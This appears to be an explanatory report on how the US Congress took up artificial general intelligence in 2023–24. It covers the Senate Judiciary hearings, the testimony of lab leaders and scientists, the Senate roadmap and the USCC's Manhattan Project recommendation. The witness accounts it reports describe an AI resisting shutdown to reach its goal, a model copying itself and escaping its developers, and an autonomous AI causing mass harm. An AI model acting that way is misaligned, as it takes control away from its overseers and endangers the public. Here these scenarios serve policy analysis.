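# Artificial General Intelligence in the US Congress, from the 2023 Hearings to the 2024 Manhattan Project Recommendation

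## What was Congress being asked to judge, and how can its seriousness be measured?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that is roughly as capable as a person across most or all mental tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other companies, often called labs, are trying to build it. Between May 2023 and December 2024, the US Congress heard sworn testimony that they might succeed within years. In the same period, three groups published major documents on AI policy or technology competition with China: four senators, a task force of 24 House members, and a commission that advises Congress on China. The commission went furthest, recommending a government-funded race to AGI modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb.

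How seriously legislators took the prospect of AGI is harder to establish than the volume of documents suggests, because people used the term to mean different things and most of what Congress produces on any subject is not legally binding.

### What AGI means

The best-known definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Our vision for the future of AGI*, also on OpenAI's website, describes it as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". The principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, issued in 2026 put less emphasis on AGI than the charter did, as Heise reported in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

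Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, gave senators a looser definition, describing AGI as AI that is "roughly as smart as a human" (Toner, 2024, *Written testimony of Helen Toner*). Jim Mitre of RAND, a policy research organization, later gave another Senate subcommittee an intermediate definition, in which AGI would have human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks (Mitre, 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*).

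The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's (USCC) *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) gives the strictest definition of AGI, describing it as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains". It adds that such systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second description is more demanding than the first, since a system could equal an ordinary person in every domain and still lose to the best specialist in each. It comes close to what Toner and others call superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

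| Definition | Range of tasks | Human standard | Must the system work on its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, charter | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans, with no indication of which humans | Yes |
| Toner | Unspecified | About level with a human | Unspecified |
| Mitre | A wide variety of cognitive tasks | Human level or above | Unspecified |
| USCC | All cognitive domains, every task | Better than the sharpest minds | Unspecified |

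A senator who said that AGI was decades away could be right by the commission's definition and badly wrong by the one in OpenAI's charter. Suppose a company built a system that, without supervision, did the work of accountants, programmers, paralegals and call-center staff better than the people who now do it, and through robots did the same for the work of drivers and warehouse hands. Suppose the best trial lawyers and novelists still outperformed it. The system would be AGI under OpenAI's charter, and millions of workers would feel the effects, but it would not meet the commission's definition because some people would still be better at some tasks.

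Toner told the senators that disputes over definitions often derail policy conversations about AGI, and that a perfect definition was not what mattered. She said companies were spending billions of dollars on machines that could do a growing share of human tasks and seemed to be making progress, which was reason enough to prepare. This position is reasonable for someone drafting an audit rule, but it helps less in working out what a legislator believed, since agreeing or disagreeing that "AGI is close" means little until we know which AGI the speaker had in mind. Toner also told the senators that researchers had no agreed method for working out how fast development was moving toward AGI, so members could not settle the matter by measurement either.

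### How the subject reached Congress in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes text on request, in November 2022, and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter that called on labs to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. At the end of May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence letter that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the second letter.

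Between the two letters, on May 16, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held the first of a planned series of hearings on rules for AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee published the record as *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). The chair, Democrat Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, opened by playing a recording that sounded like him. Software trained on his floor speeches had produced the voice, and ChatGPT had written the words. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said the hearing could not have happened a year earlier, because the technology had not yet come to wide public attention. He wondered whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb.

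Members also regretted Congress's failure to act on social media, which Blumenthal cited in arguing that it now had an obligation to act on AI before the threats became real. Most of the threats he listed were familiar: disinformation, housing discrimination, impersonation fraud and deepfakes. He called the loss of jobs on the scale of a new industrial revolution "perhaps the biggest nightmare". Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, asked whether AI was a change of degree or of kind, and said the experts he had heard from suggested it was a change of kind. None of the three senators who gave opening statements used the term AGI. Alarm about AI brought the subject to Congress, but a legislator could fully share that alarm without expecting human-level AI.

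### Four kinds of document, none of them law

A federal bill becomes law when both chambers pass it and the president signs it, or when two-thirds of each chamber override a veto. Nothing that Congress heard or received about AGI in these two years became law, and each type of document is evidence of something different.

At a hearing, a committee questions witnesses, usually in public. The Judiciary Committee swears in its witnesses, which obliges them to give their honest opinion but doesn't make their forecasts accurate. In May 2023, each senator had seven minutes for questions and could send more in writing afterwards. A transcript shows what legislators had heard by a certain date and which points they pursued, but the claims in the testimony are the witness's own. If a lab's chief executive tells a senator that AGI is close and the senator moves on to copyright, the transcript establishes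 little more than that the senator was told.

Four senators produced the Senate roadmap of May 2024: Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and Martin Heinrich, both Democrats, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. They wrote in the introduction to the Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that they had come together because they all recognized that AI could bring profound changes. Miller, Lennett and Hendrix report in *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (2024) that the senators prepared the 31-page document by holding off-the-record briefings, including the first classified briefing solely on AI for all senators, and then nine "Insight Forums" with invited experts in the fall of 2023.

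The four senators conceded that the roadmap was no "exhaustive menu of policy proposals" and hoped that it would "stimulate momentum" for bipartisan bills, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Working Group's AI Policy Roadmap Calls for $32B Funding Boost*. The $32 billion a year in that headline was a request. FedScoop's *Government AI funding among priorities in Senate working group roadmap* reported that the senators encouraged the executive branch and appropriators, the legislators who write spending bills, to support it. The roadmap is good evidence of what a majority leader and two senators of the other party were willing to sign together, but it did not commit the other 96 senators to anything.

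The House task force was larger. Its co-chairs, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, and 22 colleagues consulted more than 100 experts, officials and business leaders, according to The Hill. Their December 2024 report contains 66 findings and 89 recommendations, according to the Computing Research Association's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024). Lieu called the report "only the first step" in *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024), released by Leader Jeffries's office. A consensus report is a fair guide to what members of both parties could accept, but its omissions are hard to interpret. Members may leave a topic out because they think it fanciful, cannot agree on it, or mean to return to it.

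The USCC differs in that its members are not legislators. Congress created it in 2000, and the four party leaders in the two chambers each choose three of its twelve members, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Fact Sheet*. Its governing statute, in the U.S. Code under *United States-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, requires an annual report with recommendations for action by Congress or the president. The commission may hold hearings and take evidence, but it has no power to carry out its recommendations.

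In most cases, Congress has no obligation to act on a commission's work or even respond to it, according to *Congressional Commissions* (2026), a report by Congress's own research staff at the Congressional Research Service. The report discusses temporary commissions, and the USCC is a standing one, but its recommendations are advisory in the same way. The report also describes a complaint from critics that setting up a commission lets legislators claim credit for addressing a controversial subject without taking a position on it.

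Some coverage of the 2024 recommendation blurred the distinction between Congress and the commission advising it. The Decoder headlined its story *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, though the text correctly attributed the idea to a commission. *US Congress Eyes Manhattan-Style Project to Lead AGI Development* (Valverde, 2024) went further and said that Congress was considering such a program. Others were more careful. The Washington Times (2024) wrote of a "congressionally chartered panel", and Burgan, a reporter for the trade publication MeriTalk, of a "congressional advisory body". Anyone who went by the first two headlines would conclude that by November 2024 Congress itself wanted to race to AGI, when in fact twelve appointees had advised it to.

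### A yardstick with four levels

Words and actions can be ranked by how much they commit the people behind them. The chapters that follow use four levels, from weakest to strongest:

1. A legislator or official body mentions AGI, or plainly describes human-level AI without using the name.
2. They say that it may be near, meaning within about ten years of the statement.
3. They ask for preparation specific to AGI.
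4. Congress commits law or money to that preparation.

The step from the first level to the second is easy to misjudge. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, has said that "in our lifetime" there will be new species whose intelligence surpasses our own. The claim is startling from a member of Congress, but it falls short of the second level because "in our lifetime" could mean much longer than ten years.

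The third level needs its own test, because legislators ask for many things related to AI. A workable test is whether the measure would still make much sense if AGI were fifty years away. More money for AI research would, so the roadmap's $32 billion does not qualify by itself. The "AGI Safety Act" that Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, said he was working on at a 2025 House hearing on China does qualify. It would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to humans, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. The USCC's recommendation also reaches the third level, but it could not reach the fourth, which only Congress can supply.

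This test will miss some legislators who took the warning about AGI seriously. Toner recommended transparency requirements, outside audits and whistleblower protections because they would help with present-day problems as well as with AGI. A senator worried about AGI might support these measures without ever mentioning it.

A speech is weak evidence of seriousness because members can fit their words to the audience and contradict them a month later with little consequence. A vote goes on the record under the member's name, and opponents can use it at the next election. An appropriation takes money that other members wanted for something else. Introducing a bill is closer to giving a speech than to casting a vote. Members introduced more than 100 bills on AI in the 2023–24 session, The Hill reported, and most did not pass.

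*What Washington Says About AGI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, tried to measure belief from words alone and ran into these difficulties. It used one AI model to search for every sitting member's public statements on AI and another to score how seriously each member took AGI. It counted about 20 members as believers, with no clear split between the parties, and found no substantial quotations about AI for 151 members. Sherman's remark comes from this collection. The essay included Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, among the 20 and quoted him as saying that AI is likely to be one of the century's most consequential technologies, but someone who expected nothing like AGI could say the same. The essay acknowledged that its scores were noisy. It is useful for finding quotations, but the count of 20 is best taken as a rough guess.

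The fourth level also has a weakness, because Congress can fail to act for reasons unrelated to what its members believe. Durbin told the May 2023 hearing that the Senate was created to "slow things down" and that Congress was not designed for rapid technological change. Members may also agree about what is coming but disagree about the remedy. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, based on a reporter's compilation of members' statements and bills, found that views now largely follow party lines, with Democrats generally wanting more guardrails and most Republicans favoring a hands-off approach. A Republican who expected AGI by 2030 could vote against every safety bill without contradiction. The lack of legislation is therefore strong evidence that legislators had not prepared for AGI, but only weak evidence that they dismissed it.

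## What did lab leaders and scientists tell the Senate about AGI in 2023?

The Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held two hearings in 2023 at which witnesses discussed AGI under oath. On May 16 it heard Sam Altman of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University known for his criticism of current AI. On July 25 it heard Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic; Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for helping to develop deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley.

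Of these six, only Bengio said human-level AI might arrive within ten years, at the early end of his range. Marcus suggested fifty years, Altman and Russell gave no date, and Montgomery did not discuss the subject. Amodei's forecast of two to three years, which made headlines, was about biological weapons. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired both hearings, nevertheless told the July witnesses that they all seemed to agree superhuman AI might be a couple of years away.

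### How a question about extinction became a question about jobs

Altman (2023) wrote in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* that OpenAI existed to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity and that the company had reserved AGI technologies for its nonprofit arm to govern. He gave no date for AGI, and he described current models as statistical prediction machines, similar to the auto-complete on a phone but far larger. When he summarized OpenAI's charter aloud on May 16, he spoke of spreading the benefits of "AI", where his written version had "AGI". Neither of the other witnesses used the term in an opening statement, so the senators had not heard it from any witness when questioning began.

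Blumenthal went first. He asked about labels that would tell users how far to trust AI-generated content, then turned to jobs. He quoted Altman as having called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and suggested that Altman might have meant its effect on jobs, which Blumenthal again called his own biggest nightmare. He asked Altman what his biggest nightmare was and whether he shared the concern about jobs.

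This is an odd reading of the quotation, because few people would call mass unemployment a threat to humanity's existence, even though it could ruin lives and economies. Still, Blumenthal had asked Altman directly for his worst fear, and Altman answered only the part about jobs. He expected a significant impact that was hard to predict. He said GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature" and was good at tasks rather than whole jobs. He also said it would eliminate some jobs and create better ones, and that reducing the harm to workers would be mostly up to government. Montgomery, whom Blumenthal asked next, also talked about jobs and described IBM's pledge to train 30 million people by 2030.

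Marcus brought up AGI. He said that new technologies had always created new professions, but that he thought this one would be different. In the long run, he said, AGI would replace a large fraction of human jobs, though nobody knew whether that would take ten years or a hundred. He added that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that it would be relevant to find out what was, since Altman had never said.

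Blumenthal invited Altman to respond. Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He said this could happen in many ways, and that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong". He did not mention extinction, loss of control or superhuman intelligence. Blumenthal then gave the floor to Josh Hawley, who asked whether language models could predict public opinion and help campaigns manipulate voters.

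Altman largely left unanswered the most direct question any senator asked about existential danger in May, and the senator did not press him. Altman's views were more definite than his answer suggested. Two weeks later he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

### What the May witnesses said about timing

Marcus told Blumenthal that "we're not that close" to AGI, despite the media hype. He predicted that in twenty years people would laugh at how unreliable the AI of 2023 had been, how limited its reasoning was and how poorly it planned. His figure for AGI was "maybe let's say it's 50 years", but he seems to have chosen a round number to make a point about labor, so it is better read as "decades" than as a considered estimate.

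Later Blumenthal asked Marcus how soon self-aware, self-learning AI would be practical. Marcus said he had no idea about self-awareness, because he thought nobody really understood what it was. He said current systems showed some modest self-improvement, and a lot more could come in two years or in twenty. No senator asked him to reconcile the two-year figure with his fifty-year estimate, even though an AI that could substantially improve itself might reach human level much sooner than engineers could get it there without such help.

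Altman was vaguer about timing. He said of the approach to AGI that "this may take a long time. I'm not sure." Near the end of the hearing, he said that more capable systems, which would bring challenges beyond the current ones, were "maybe not super far" away. The remarks are consistent, since a system could be much more capable than GPT-4 and still fall well short of AGI, but both are too imprecise to check against events.

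Altman was clearer about what AGI meant for regulation. Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, told him she could not imagine a licensing scheme that could cover so vast a tool. Altman replied that he wanted licensing because of where the technology was heading, not because of what models could already do. He said AGI would be powerful enough that governments should treat it as seriously as other very powerful technologies. But he would have required a license well short of AGI. When Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked which capabilities should trigger one, Altman suggested the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or behavior and the ability to help create novel biological agents.

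Other members also supported Altman's licensing proposal. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared it to the rules for building a nuclear power plant, and Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, later made the same comparison. Neither mentioned AGI, which was Altman's reason for proposing licensing.

Hirono came closer than anyone else in May to asking for preparation specific to AGI, and she was the only senator at either hearing to use the term. "I agree," she said, adding that by the time people were talking about AGI they were talking about major harms. She asked Marcus what kind of regulation could deal with future problems, "especially with AGI". Marcus suggested something like the Food and Drug Administration's review of new drugs, with developers having to show outside scientists that a product's benefits outweighed its harms. As an example of risk, he cited Auto-GPT, an open-source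 program that gave a language model access to the internet and to source code. After this short exchange, Hirono asked Montgomery how rules based on the use of AI could distinguish a request for a joke from a request for election fraud.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress do not understand AI, that this may not stop them from regulating it badly, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community "intentionally or unintentionally could use artificial intelligence to kill all of us". He then asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English. His third hypothesis is about reckless people and does not require human-level AI, since a narrow program that helped someone design a deadly pathogen would be enough. Altman went beyond misuse by people and proposed safety tests that would check, among other things, whether a model could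 copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. Kennedy asked him to send the details, then asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules and whether he made a lot of money.

Two other times, Altman brought up far more powerful systems and the senator questioning him changed the subject. He told Chris Coons of Delaware that building a "super powerful AI system in secret" and releasing it all at once would not go well. Coons, with two and a half minutes left, returned to a question about training methods. Altman told Cory Booker of New Jersey that when OpenAI began, hardly anyone in respectable circles would consider the idea that AGI was possible, and that this had changed a lot. Booker asked whether OpenAI would ever run advertisements. Senators had seven minutes each and reason to save that time for their own questions, so these interruptions are weak evidence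 of indifference.

Toward the end of the hearing, Marcus said they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk", though he did not think the technology was at that stage. Altman called the focus on current risks appropriate but asked for time on later ones too. Blumenthal, who mentioned that he had talked to Altman privately, answered that the danger from more capable AI "may be closer than a lot of people appreciate". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, this was the only time in nearly three hours that a senator suggested such dangers might be near.

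### What Amodei, Bengio and Russell forecast in July

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, gave senators both a forecast and a method for forecasting. He wrote that the power of an AI system can be roughly measured by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips, and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. On these figures, the product grows between about sixfold and twentyfold a year. It would grow about 30-fold over two years at the slower rate, or 8,000-fold over three years at the faster rate.

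The calculation measures what goes into a system. Using it to forecast what the system will be able to do requires assuming that abilities will keep improving as the inputs grow. Amodei made this assumption because he had helped document the trend at OpenAI in 2018 and had seen it hold many times since.

He sorted the risks by when they would arrive. Bias, privacy violations and misinformation were already present or about to be. In two to three years, AI might become so good at science and engineering that people could misuse it to cause large-scale destruction, above all through biology. Over the long term, autonomous systems might become hard to control and, at the extreme, threaten humanity. He gave no written date for the long-term risks. He called them "at least potentially real" but abstract and distant, and thought it might be best to approach them by dealing with nearer risks first.

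Amodei based his biological forecast on six months of work with biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks, and Anthropic studied whether AI could supply it. The models of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating two to three years ahead, Amodei saw a substantial risk that AI would fill in all of them unless developers and governments put safeguards in place. He kept the findings vague and offered senators private briefings, so nobody could check the evidence from the public testimony alone. The forecast did not depend on AGI, because an AI that could guide someone through a laboratory procedure might still be unable to do most people's jobs.

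Under questioning, Amodei said a little more about the long-term risks. He told Blumenthal that the dangers from "truly autonomous models" were more than two to three years away, but "might not be a whole lot more than that". He told Hawley much the same, and later put the risk of AI copying itself without human help at "some unspecified period" after the biological risks. He urged Congress to aim for 2025 or 2026, with "some chance of 2024", as the date by which restraints needed to be in place, chiefly against biological misuse.

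Some press coverage lost these distinctions. Bloomberg News' *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) began by reporting that Amodei had warned senators AI was much closer to overtaking human intelligence than anticipated. The closest he came to saying this was in his comments on autonomous AI, but autonomy is different from human-level ability. A computer worm, for example, spreads without human help but is not intelligent. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* more accurately reported that he feared AI-designed viruses and other bioweapons in as little as two years.

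In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) forecast when human-level AI might arrive, defining it as AI "comparable to or stronger than humans on most cognitive tasks". He had previously expected it to take between a few decades and a century, but now thought a few years to a couple of decades plausible. He said that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, with whom he had shared the Turing Award, agreed. He changed his mind because systems became much more capable when developers combined familiar methods with far more data and computing power.

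The three prizewinners disagreed about what remained to be done. Hinton thought researchers probably had all the necessary ingredients. Bengio and LeCun thought AI had mostly mastered intuition but still lacked parts of reasoning, though Bengio suspected from his own work that a breakthrough might be close. This disagreement helps to explain why Bengio's range was so wide. Progress would be fairly predictable if all the ingredients were known, because it would depend mainly on scale, but no one can predict when a missing idea will be discovered.

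Bengio thought a machine built on the principles of human intelligence would probably soon surpass people at most cognitive tasks, because computers can learn from many sources at once, share what they have learned and copy themselves. He also explained how such a machine might escape control without anyone intending it. Someone gives it a goal, it works out that it cannot reach the goal if a person turns it off, and it therefore resists. He wrote that this could emerge "in as little as a few years".

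Bengio told the subcommittee that the range was "a few years or decades". In a later statement to Schumer's Insight Forums, he put AGI between a few years and a few decades away, this time defining it as autonomous systems that match or surpass people in most or all knowledge work. The far end of the range had become looser, but the near end, which mattered most to his argument, had not moved. He warned that scientists and regulators would probably not be ready if human-level AI came within five years. He gave no probabilities for any of these dates. A senator could fairly conclude from his testimony that AGI within ten years was a possibility worth preparing for, but not that Bengio expected it.

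In *AI Regulation*, Russell gave the most demanding definition of AGI, "machines that match or exceed human capabilities in every relevant dimension". He said that many researchers saw it on the horizon, but he gave no date of his own. He thought language models were not AGI but a piece of the puzzle, and that researchers did not yet understand the piece's shape or where it fit. He told the senators that about $10 billion a month was going into AGI startups, roughly ten times the National Science Foundation's budget for all the sciences.

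Russell's main concern was what would happen if researchers succeeded in building AGI. In his written testimony, published by his research center in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (Russell, 2023), he asked how people could keep power forever over entities that would eventually become more powerful than they were. He explained at the hearing that machines pursue the objectives people give them even when those objectives are badly specified, much as King Midas got exactly what he asked for. The problem was worse with language models, because they learn to imitate people and nobody knows what goals they pick up in the process.

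| Witness | What the forecast was about | When |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus | AGI, undefined | "Not that close"; perhaps 50 years |
| Marcus | Much more self-improvement by AI | 2 years or 20 |
| Altman | AGI, undefined | May take a long time; unsure |
| Altman | Systems that bring risks beyond today's | "Maybe not super far" |
| Amodei | AI that supplies every missing step for a biological attack, without safeguards | 2–3 years |
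| Amodei | "Truly autonomous" AI | More than 2–3 years, but perhaps not much more |
| Bengio | AI at or above human level on most cognitive tasks | A few years to a couple of decades |
| Bengio | Loss of control over an AI | Possibly within a few years |
| Russell | AGI that matches people in every relevant dimension | No date; "on the horizon" for many researchers |

### Blumenthal on superhuman AI, Hawley on corporate control

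Blumenthal opened the July hearing by saying that the word he kept hearing about AI, in Connecticut and elsewhere, was "scary". The science-fiction image of an out-of-control, autonomous AI that could copy itself held people's attention, and he said the written testimony had reinforced such fears. He wanted a new agency to make rules and also pay for research into countermeasures against autonomous, out-of-control AI, including systems that resist being turned off.

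Senator Richard Blumenthal's first questions, however, were about the 2024 election. He said nothing focuses the attention of Congress like an election, and he asked each witness about deepfakes, disinformation and the manipulation of vote counts. His office's press release afterwards, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO and Academic Leaders*, also put election security ahead of other topics.

He turned to superhuman AI in his second round of questions. "I think all of you agree we're not decades away," he told the witnesses, adding that it was perhaps just a couple of years away. He said they had described the technology in terms of viruses, pandemics and toxic chemicals. He imagined an AI that would decide on its own to develop a pandemic virus, stop Joe Biden from being the next president, or poison Washington's water supply.

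Blumenthal seems to have taken Amodei's estimate of two to three years for people misusing AI to cause biological harm and applied it to AI that acts by itself and surpasses people. The witnesses had not agreed on that timeline. None of the three told him outright that he was mistaken, but two of them distinguished the two risks in their answers. Amodei said the risks from autonomous models would come later than the biological ones. Bengio said the timing was very uncertain and could be a few years or a couple of decades, because research is impossible to predict. He also estimated that the right regulation could cut the chance of a rogue AI perhaps a hundredfold, but did not say how he had calculated this.

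Even so, Blumenthal had said in public that superhuman AI might be very near, which puts him at the second of the four levels of commitment. His call for countermeasures arguably reaches the third, since research on stopping an AI that resists being shut down would hardly be urgent if AGI were fifty years away. But he also wanted the same agency to deal with human criminals and ordinary malfunctions. He then asked whether the law should require "safety brakes", a way to shut down a dangerous system, and whether companies should have to report serious incidents. Amodei supported both. Blumenthal also favored licensing, which became part of the framework that he and Hawley published that September.

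Hawley was just as alarmed, but about corporate power. In his opening statement he said "the true nightmare" would be a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI and acted as governments unto themselves. He spent his first round of questions on ownership. Amodei said press reports that Google had invested $300 million in Anthropic for a stake of at least 10 percent sounded broadly correct. Hawley also cited reports that Microsoft's stake in OpenAI approached 49 percent. Russell had just told the subcommittee that he had spent a decade on the problem of control, meaning human control over machines, whereas Hawley was asking which companies controlled the technology.

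A later exchange shows how little Hawley took up the other problem. He asked what would happen to AI if China invaded Taiwan, where much of the world's chip supply originates. Amodei replied that moving chip production to the United States might take five or seven years, but some very dangerous applications were two to three years away and truly autonomous AI perhaps not much further. Hawley agreed that the supply chain mattered, then turned to an article about poorly paid workers in Kenya who had screened violent material for ChatGPT. At the end of the hearing, after Amodei had urged Congress to have restraints in place by 2025 or 2026, Hawley asked whether AI companies should pay people for the use of their personal data.

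### How many senators raised AGI

The count covers every senator who spoke about the subject of the hearing. A senator counts as having raised AGI if they named AGI or superhuman AI, or described an AI that would generally match or surpass people or escape their control. Calling AI transformative or comparing it to the atom bomb does not count, and neither does a witness mentioning AGI in answer to the senator's questions.

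Thirteen senators spoke in May, and two of them, Blumenthal and Hirono, raised AGI. Kennedy is a borderline case. The other ten asked only about present or foreseeable harms and how to regulate them. Coons and Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota asked about elections, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee about songwriters' copyright and privacy, and Alex Padilla of California about bias and the treatment of languages other than English. Durbin and Graham focused on liability and who would regulate AI. Graham also asked whether a drone could pick its own target, but that question was about a specialized weapon. Ossoff asked about policing, privacy and children, Booker about the power of a few large companies, and Welch about a new agency. Hawley asked "Did I miss anything?" after listing AI's risks as lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behavior and opinions, and damage to elections.

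Even two is a generous figure, because Blumenthal quoted Altman on superhuman intelligence only to treat the remark as one about jobs.

In July the Senate Judiciary Committee listed five senators as present, and four of them spoke. Blumenthal raised superhuman AI, but Hawley, Klobuchar and Blackburn did not. The share who raised it rose from two in thirteen to one in four, but only because so few took part.

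Accounts from the time give a stronger impression. IBJ wrote that the July hearing showed how quickly worries about AI surpassing human intelligence had moved from science fiction to the mainstream. In *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted such discussions, commended the witnesses and committee members for a substantive discussion of existential risk. Both descriptions fit the witnesses well, but Blumenthal was the only senator they fit.

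### Why the July hearing sounded different

Superhuman AI took up far more of the July hearing than the May one. The simplest explanation is that the subcommittee had invited different people. The May witnesses were an executive who wanted to regulate particular uses of AI, a scientist who thought AGI was decades away and a lab leader who avoided specifics. All three July witnesses had signed the statement on extinction, and they all discussed loss of control in their testimony. Alternatively, the senators themselves may have become more concerned.

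Four senators spoke at both hearings, which allows a rough test.

| Senator | May 16 | July 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal | Accuracy labels, jobs, privacy; briefly, superhuman and self-aware AI | Elections, superhuman AI, countermeasures, shutdown, open-source models |
| Hawley | Manipulation of voters, the fight for attention, a pause, lawsuits | Corporate control, chips and Taiwan, foreign labor, personal data |
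| Klobuchar | False election information, local news | Fake political content, scams, researchers' access to data |
| Blackburn | Songwriters' copyright, privacy | Privacy, songwriters' copyright |

Of the four senators, only Blumenthal moved his questions toward AGI. The other three stayed with the subjects they had pursued in May, and Blackburn returned to Jukebox, the same OpenAI music program. Since all four were at the same hearing, alarming witnesses were not enough to make senators ask about superhuman AI. The results also do not support a general change among senators.

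Blumenthal's remarks show clear signs of the witnesses' influence. He attributed the pace of AI to the number of chips, their speed and the effectiveness of algorithms, the same three factors as in Amodei's written testimony. His call for research on countermeasures matches one of Bengio's main recommendations, and his example of a machine that resists being turned off is also Bengio's. He took the story of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, from Russell's written testimony and used it to argue that people have repeatedly underestimated human ingenuity. The story is a good reason not to rule out AGI, but it cannot show that AGI is near.

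But by the end of the May hearing, he had already told Altman that greater dangers might be closer than many people realized. He and Hawley had also agreed that day to hold more hearings and invite more experts, so the choice of Bengio and Russell may reflect a growing interest in superhuman AI. He also had more time in July, when three colleagues asked questions instead of twelve, so he could spend his first round on elections and still have several turns left for superhuman AI.

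Blumenthal was already uneasy in May, and he probably found a more detailed case for concern in the July testimony and had the time to pursue it. It is harder to tell whether anyone else on the subcommittee grew more concerned, because nine of the senators who spoke in May, including Hirono and Kennedy, did not speak in July.

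## How did the Senate's 2024 AI roadmap treat AGI?

Four senators published a 31-page AI roadmap on May 15, 2024, and four of its sentences concern AGI. The senators encouraged Senate committees to define AGI, judge how likely and how dangerous it was, and then work out a policy. They named no committee, set no deadline and requested no money for this work, though they asked for at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI innovation. Five months earlier, experts they had invited to a closed meeting told them that human-level AI might arrive within ten years.

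### Nine closed forums

When Schumer announced his plans for AI policy in June 2023, he argued that committee hearings like Blumenthal's were not enough. To justify a new process, he cited experts who predicted that the world could be "wholly unrecognizable" in just a few years, as Miller reported in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (2023).

After three briefings that summer, Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young hosted the Insight Forums between September 13 and December 6. More than 150 experts attended. According to the Senate AI Working Group, the four senators moderated and invited every other senator. The first forum brought together Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates, and union and civil rights leaders. Later forums covered innovation, jobs, uses of AI in fields such as health care and housing, elections, privacy, copyright and national security. Only the eighth was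 mainly about long-term risk.

The public could not watch the forums. *The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, was among those who questioned whether they were open and inclusive enough. The secrecy also limits what anyone can learn about the senators' views. For the eighth forum, the available record consists of participants' written statements, Schumer's opening and closing remarks, a few press reports and a one-paragraph summary in the roadmap's appendix.

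### What Schumer put to the forum on doomsday scenarios

The December 6 forum was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Alignment means getting AI to reliably do what its developers intend. The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* contains statements from fifteen of the seventeen experts who attended. Bengio and Russell returned from the July hearing, and OpenAI and Anthropic each sent a senior scientist. Two of the best-known skeptics of catastrophic risk also attended: Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, and Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The rest included a trade union official, a biosecurity specialist and the head of the robot maker Boston Dynamics.

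Schumer planned an hour of discussion on risks and an hour on solutions. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), he said the goal was to discuss the dangers concretely and soberly without causing panic. He expected the discussion to touch on the push to build "Artificial General Intelligence, or super-intelligent AI", which people might come to see as a "digital god". He wanted to know how many more breakthroughs on the scale of ChatGPT it would take to reach superintelligence, and whether other countries would follow if the United States adopted guardrails to prevent or slow AGI.

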